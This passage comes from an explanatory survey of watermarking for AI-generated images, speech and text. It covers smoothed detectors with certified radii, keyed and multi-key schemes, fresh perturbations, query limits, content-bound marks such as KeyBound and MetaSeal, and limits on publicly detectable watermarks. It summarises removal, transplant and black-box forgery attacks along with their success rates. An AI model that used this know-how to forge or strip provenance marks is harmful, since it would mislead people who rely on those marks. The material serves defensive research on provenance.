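2. Decode the watermark from every copy and record the share of bits that match the correct one.
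3. Take the median share. Report a watermark if it is at least 0.83, or 25 of the 30 bits.

They measure the size of a change as the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. For any change smaller than R, the new median must lie between two percentiles of the shares measured on the original image. These percentiles are

Φ(−R/σ) and Φ(R/σ),

where Φ gives the share of a standard normal distribution below a value. With R = 0.1, they are the 16th and the 84th. If at least 25 bits match in 90% of the noisy copies of a marked image, the 16th percentile is above the threshold, so no change smaller than 0.1 can remove the mark. (The published method also allows for sampling error, with a confidence level of 99.9%.)

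The guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the watermark, the decoder and the noise level, but it covers only small changes. Each test image had 49,152 values (128 by 128 pixels in three colour channels). If those values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.1 spread evenly over the image alters each one by about 0.00045, roughly a ninth of one step on the usual 0-to-255 scale. Larger radii require more extreme percentiles, and with R = 0.3 the mark would have to survive in about 99.9% of the noisy copies.

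Smoothing also helped with changes that no guarantee covered. When Jiang and colleagues heavily compressed marked images, the original detector missed up to 25% of them and the smoothed one missed almost none.

The guarantee doesn't depend on where the mark came from. Suppose an examiner receives two images, one from the provider's model and one that a forger made from a photograph. For each image, at least 25 bits match in 90% of the noisy copies. The calculation uses only those shares, so the forged mark gets the same guarantee against later edits as the genuine one.

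Smoothing puts some limit on forgery. If the 84th percentile for an unmarked photograph is below the threshold, no change smaller than 0.1 can make the detector report a watermark in it. But a forger can make a larger change, and the black-box attack that Jiang and colleagues tested always succeeded when larger changes were allowed. An examiner usually has only the final image, so they can't measure how much the forger changed the original photograph.

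Making a watermark more robust can help forgers. Zhang, Dong and colleagues (2026) found in *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* that robust training left more of the owner's message exposed in a marked image, and that a single such image could be enough for a forgery. They reduced the leak by adding a penalty for it during training. Their results concern images, but they show why a watermark shouldn't be judged only by how well it survives editing.

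### Secret keys and mixed signals

A secret key prevents an attacker from running the detector independently. Gesny and Giboulot (2026), in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?*, point out that modern neural image watermarks have no such key, so erasing or copying the mark becomes trivial once someone publishes the detector. They compared two modern schemes with Broken-Arrows, an older keyed one, on 200 images. Even when they gave the attacker Broken-Arrows' key, reliably removing its mark required changes about ten times as large as those needed for the modern schemes. However, one of the modern schemes resisted some heavily distorting attacks better than Broken-Arrows did.

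If a key is kept secret, outsiders must trust whoever holds it. An attacker can still learn from the model's output which outputs the key makes more likely, as happened in the attacks on text watermarks.

Aremu and colleagues propose using several keys to make such learning less useful. The program picks one of r keys at random for each answer, and the detector accepts a text as genuine only if exactly one key gives a significant score. An attacker who learns from a mixture of answers tends to imitate several keys at once, which reveals the forgery. If each key responds independently to the forged text with probability p, the chance that exactly one responds is

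r × p × (1 − p)^(r − 1).

With four keys and p = 0.9, this is only 0.4%. The attacker can raise it to at most 42%, by choosing p = 1/4, so the theoretical guarantee is weak. In experiments, the success rate for harmful forged text fell from as much as 87% with one key to as little as 1% with four. The formula assumes that the attacker can't sort the collected answers by key and that the detector is private.

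The method can also wrongly flag a genuine document as a forgery. If a user joins two long answers from the same model, the answers have a three in four chance of carrying different keys, and a detector that finds both keys would classify the document as forged.

### Fresh perturbations and limits on queries

An examiner who chooses the perturbations after receiving an input prevents an adversary from preparing for a particular set. Suppose a forged text keeps its readout under 80% of the rewordings an examiner might use. If the examiner announces twenty of them in advance, the forger can make sure the text keeps its readout under those twenty. If the examiner instead draws twenty at random after receiving the text, and the results are independent, the text keeps its readout under all twenty only about 1% of the time.

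Testing with random rewordings doesn't help against a forgery that is stable under nearly all possible rewordings. A text that survives 99% of them has an 82% chance of passing twenty random ones, whether it is forged or genuine. An examiner who requires a text to pass all twenty would wrongly reject 18% of genuine texts with that stability and still accept most of the equally stable forgeries. Two examiners can also draw different rewordings and reach different results, unless they agree on a way to generate the same draws after submission.

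Fresh draws work only if the adversary can't keep trying. At a pass rate of 1.2% per attempt, a hundred attempts give about a 70% chance of at least one pass. Limiting queries to the detector reduces this risk and makes black-box attacks harder, since they use the detector's outputs to improve the next attempt. In experiments by Jiang and colleagues, smoothing forced the attacker to make larger changes for a given number of queries.

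Query limits also hinder honest users, such as independent researchers who need many detector queries to measure error rates properly. Exempting these researchers helps, but anyone who misused an exempt account could keep probing the detector. Limits on detector queries also don't affect attacks that learn only from the model's answers.

### Tying the mark to its content

If a watermark is the same in every image or recording, a forger may be able to copy it into something else. *KeyBound* (Zhu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) makes the mark depend on the speech that carries it. A secret key scrambles a 16-bit message, and a neural network shapes the mark to fit the recording's spectrum. Anyone with the detector can check whether a recording is marked, but only the key holder can read the message.

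The detector accepts a message if at least 14 of its 16 bits are correct. With a wrong key the bits are random, so the chance of acceptance is at most 137/65,536, or about 0.2%. When Zhu and colleagues moved genuine marks to unrelated recordings, the detector accepted 4%, about twenty times that rate. The 0.2% limit doesn't apply to transplanted marks because the key holder embedded their bits, so they aren't random.

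The same transplant succeeded 59% of the time with AudioSeal, 23% with Timbre and never with WavMark, three existing schemes that don't use a key. KeyBound's detector accepted every transplant when the mark wasn't tied to the recording. Tying them together also made the mark more audible, lowering a standard speech quality score from 3.64 to 3.03. KeyBound doesn't use a digital signature, and Zhu and colleagues say that someone who can imitate the marking program might still create a forgery. A network trained to remove the mark reduced detection to 2% without audible damage.

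MetaSeal, the subject of *MetaSeal* (Zhou, Ding and colleagues, 2025), does use a signature. The owner signs with a private key, and anyone can check the result with a matching public key:

1. A captioning model writes a short description of the image.
2. The owner signs the description.
3. A program puts the description and the signature into a QR code, and a neural network hides the code in the image.
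4. To check an image, the network recovers the code. The public key shows whether the signature is valid, and the examiner can compare the description with the image.

A forger can't sign a new description without the private key, and copying an old code into a different image would leave a description that doesn't fit. However, a vague description might fit many images, and the signature doesn't show which one the owner meant. Zhou and colleagues tried two ways of moving a code to a similar image, and neither produced a readable code. They assumed the forger didn't have the neural network's weights, so checking an image still requires access to that network, even though the key for checking signatures is public.

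The drawback is that fairly ordinary edits can break the mark. Verification stayed reliable only at JPEG quality settings above 84. The smoothed detector still worked at 20, but with a much shorter message. Changing more than about 10% of the pixels often made the code unreadable. A more detailed description would be harder to reuse, but it needs a denser code, which breaks more easily. Zhou and colleagues accept this fragility because a mark that survives more changes may also verify more images that its owner never approved.

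### Robustness, public detection and unforgeability

In *On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025), Fairoze, Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found no existing scheme that survives ordinary editing, lets anyone check it and also prevents forgery. Anyone can check signed metadata, as used in the C2PA standard, and forging it is hard. But changing a single bit of the image breaks the link to the signature, and many websites remove the metadata. Watermarks survive editing better, but their owners usually have to keep the detector private.

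They proved that all three properties are possible together if the right components exist. Their design resembles MetaSeal's but replaces the caption with an embedding, a list of numbers that should stay nearly the same when someone crops or compresses the image. The owner signs the embedding and hides it in the image along with the signature. A forger would have to break the signature or find a different image with a matching embedding.

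Finding such an image is currently easy. Without an attack, one of the best embedding models distinguished altered copies from unrelated images with an AUC of 0.986. When Fairoze and colleagues let an attacker change each colour value by at most 4 steps out of 255, the AUC fell to 0.057, meaning the model usually rated unrelated images as more alike than real copies. The attack requires access to the embedding model, which must be published for the public to check images. More accurate embedding models tended to resist the attacks slightly better, but an attacker could still efficiently break every model the researchers tested.
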